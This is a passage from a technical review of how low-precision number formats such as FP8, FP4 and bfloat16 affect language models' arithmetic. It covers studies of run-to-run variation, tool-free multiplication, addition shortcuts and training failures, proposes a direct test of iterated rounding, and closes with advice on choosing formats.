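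*NVFP4-MLA* (2026) comes closer to testing the sums that matter for the theorem. It ran the matrix products inside attention in NVFP4, with a correction for a few channels that contain very large values. Average accuracy on two models was 59.82 and 80.28, against 59.80 and 80.27 in bfloat16. Only attention sums over tokens, so a counting limit should appear here, but the matching accuracy does not rule one out. A processor can still keep the totals in wider registers, and ordinary benchmarks may not need exact counts over long inputs. *K2-Horizon* notes that its own tests use short inputs and do not establish accuracy at the longest inputs the models accept.

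### Differences between runs

A model's score can also change when only the hardware changes, so small differences between formats can mislead. The result of a long floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms, which depends on the number of processors and how many requests they handle together. If two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token, a rounding error can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of its reasoning may then differ.

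*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, with the models always choosing the highest-scoring token. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and 0 in float32. That test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three answers. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was about 1 point in both 16-bit formats and 0.12 in float32.

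*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that 59% of mathematics prompts led to different outputs in bfloat16 and float16. When both runs did all their calculations in float32, every output agreed. A different output isn't necessarily worse, since many chains of reasoning lead to the right answer. Because outputs change so easily, though, a difference of a few points in a single AIME run is weak evidence about a number format. The five-problem gap between 4-bit FlatQuant and bfloat16 may be partly due to chance, but the 31-problem loss with MXFP4 is far too large for chance to explain.

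### Multiplication without tools

Writing out steps affects a model's arithmetic far more than the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit precision. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models from that year at their maximum and minimum reasoning settings. It counted an answer as correct if the first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Addition, least reasoning | Addition, most reasoning | Multiplication, least reasoning | Multiplication, most reasoning |
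|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |

With full reasoning, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got 87.2% of the products right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* notes that the model's native format is MXFP4, so it beat three of the four models in the table with 4-bit weights. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of precision.

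Small models still make many mistakes when they have to answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplication problems with factors of one to four digits. The best, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right, and the larger Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4%. On products of two three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% by chance. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. The parity of the tens digit depends only on the last two digits of each factor, so getting it right requires no long count. Still, a model that preserves parity but confuses 4 with 6 fails differently from an AC0 circuit, which gets the parity of long rows wrong. This pattern of errors was weaker in the other two Qwen models, and Bolton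 and colleagues did not find it in Llama or Gemma.

### Shortcuts in addition

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each list length. Accuracy fell steeply as the lists grew. They propose that the models look only one column ahead when they estimate a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so they carry into the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, which are two columns ahead.

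If a model guesses at random in such unclear cases, the rule predicts how often it gets the first digit right. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4% for two numbers and 88% for four. They treat all possible column sums as equally likely, although 9 is the most common sum of two random digits. With the correct frequencies, the rule gives

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{10} = 95\%$$

for two numbers, 85% for four and 55% for eleven. Gemma got 98.0% of the first digits right for two numbers when it saw one solved example. It must therefore have used some information from beyond the next column, or it would have done worse. The rule still explains well which problems are hard. Mistral and Gemma had trouble mainly where the tens added up to 9, and Llama showed the same weakness with six-digit numbers, which it writes in groups of three digits.

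Even with eleven numbers, the digits in a column add up to at most 99, and the study did not vary the number format, so a steep fall in accuracy as lists grow from 2 to 11 numbers doesn't show that a model lacked the numerical precision to add them. With 8 to 11 numbers, the models did even worse than the one-column rule predicts. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few sums that long in training.

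In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal vectors of Qwen3-4B as it added three 10-digit numbers, and found a continuous estimate of the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the exact value for the carry into the hundreds place is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry, 1. The model's errors were concentrated where the exact value was close to a whole number, as if random noise had been added to the estimate before rounding.

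This suggests how low precision could harm even a sum of three numbers. If a network held the estimate in a single bfloat16 number, 0.999 would round to 1 and create a false carry. But this would spoil only about 3% of sums of random 10-digit numbers, much less than the sharp drop that Feng and colleagues saw. Rounded weights could add further noise in every layer. Nobody has yet measured how the noise in these carry estimates changes with the number format.

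### Solutions that training does not find

A network may also fail at arithmetic because training never finds weights that work, even though they exist. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) showed this for products of two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer, four-head Transformer got about 1% of the products right. Making it six times as deep didn't help. The network learned the first and last digits but never the middle ones, which depend on the most pairs of input digits.

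They then trained the same small architecture on examples that included the intermediate steps, removing a few tokens of these after each round until only the question and answer remained. This network reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps. They found that its first layer stored products of digit pairs at earlier positions and its second layer collected the ones it needed. Another network reached 99% when the training also rewarded it for tracking the running sum behind each digit. The network that failed therefore did not fail because it was too small or too shallow.

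Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of multiplication to the need to combine digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this, because each step of long multiplication on paper combines only two digits and a carry. It argues that the distance comes from how we lay out the digits for the network. Under either explanation, the number of bits of precision is not the cause.

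Training examples that show the steps of a calculation can help even when they are rare. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), 10% or 25% of the training examples for multiplication included the steps. The trained model usually skipped the steps and got almost nothing right when it always chose the most likely token. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then raised its accuracy to 100%.

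Failed training can look like a lack of capacity. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that added two numbers almost perfectly but failed when it had to add up to nine partial products in one step. The paper concludes that six layers cannot represent this computation. But a single carry-save step reduces nine decimal numbers to two, so six layers may well be enough. Showing that six layers are too few would take a proof, or at least a much wider search over training methods.

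Parity is especially hard to learn, and computing the last digit of any long sum requires it. A network that uses all but one of the bits predicts the parity of random bits no better than chance, so training gives it almost no reward for partial progress. The float32 networks of Li and Cotterell failed to learn parity, while some of the float16 networks of Li and colleagues learned to add modulo 2. Failure on parity-like tasks is therefore poor evidence about precision unless a higher-precision network succeeds under the same training.

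### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments lengthens the list of addends while limiting the running totals to a few bits. A direct test would do both. The addends should be short, ideally single digits, so that the number of addends is the main source of difficulty. The lists could grow from ten addends to tens of thousands, and the model would have to give the total without writing out intermediate steps. Because the totals of random lists cluster around their average, the test should also include lists with unusually high and low totals, and pairs of lists whose totals differ by 1.

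Ordinary chips keep their accumulators wide, so the experimenter would have to simulate narrow ones in software and round after every addition. It would help to compare four versions of the same network:

| Weights and activations | Running totals | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 32 bits | how well the network learns the task at all |
| 8-bit weights, 32-bit activations | 32 bits | the effect of rounding the weights |
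| 8 bits | 32 bits | the effect of the storage format |
| 8 bits | 8 bits | the effect of iterated rounding |

If iterated rounding is the obstacle, only the version with 8-bit totals should fail early. With E4M3 numbers, a running count of 1s stalls at 16, so errors could begin on short lists. Extra width and layers should then delay the failure to longer lists. If all four versions fail at the same length, the training is more likely to be the cause.

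The experiments should also control for the effects of training. The experimenter could train one set of networks in float32 and round them afterwards, and train another with rounding in place, keeping a float32 copy of the weights for the updates. A third set could have weights written by hand, which would show what the format permits without training. Sums of two long numbers with the same total number of digits as the iterated sums would make a good comparison, because the input can grow while each column still has at most two digits.

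This test would show whether the mechanism behind the theorem, in which rounded totals stall, causes errors at lengths that people use. It still could not confirm or refute the theorem, which is already proved and concerns unlimited lengths.

### Choosing a number format

For arithmetic that has to be exact, the best option is to let the model call a calculator or write a program. Without tools, letting the model write out its steps helps far more than moving from 8 bits to 16. GPT-5 gained over 80 points on multiplication by reasoning first, while the 8-bit formats usually lower scores on mathematics benchmarks by about a point or less.

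Using 8 bits for both weights and activations is a safe default for models with tens of billions of parameters. Smaller models need testing, since the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model lost accuracy in FP8. If memory is the constraint, 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations usually reduce a large model's accuracy only slightly when it writes out its reasoning. They are riskier for single-step arithmetic, where Feng and colleagues measured losses of up to nearly 20 points.

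Rounding activations as well as weights to 4 bits speeds up computation, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips can multiply in FP4 only when both inputs have 4 bits, but it saves no further memory for the weights. It lowered the score of the largest K2-Horizon model by 0.74 points. The loss depends heavily on the method. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights and activations and found a noticeable loss in every format, with NVFP4 the most accurate. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) found that int4 with one scale for a whole matrix failed on Sudoku, while MXFP4, with a scale for each block, came close to full precision. Scales for small blocks are therefore the better choice for 4-bit activations, combined where possible with fine-tuning the model with the rounding in place.

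When memory is fixed, a larger model at lower precision is often the better choice. Liu and colleagues found that 32-billion-parameter models with 3-bit weights took about as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 and scored about 17 points higher on a programming benchmark. They did not make this comparison for plain arithmetic.

The accumulators and the softmax should stay at 32 bits whatever the storage format, especially if the model has to count or add over long inputs. Small networks trained on arithmetic should use float32, or at least keep a float32 copy of the weights. For results that others can reproduce exactly, Yuan, Li and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and do all calculations in float32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* measured 38% more delay from doing all calculations in float32.

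A benchmark average can hide a loss in arithmetic, so it helps to test the compressed model on the arithmetic it will have to do, with lists and numbers as long as the longest expected. Distinguishing a loss of two or three points from random variation takes several hundred problems and a few repeated runs.
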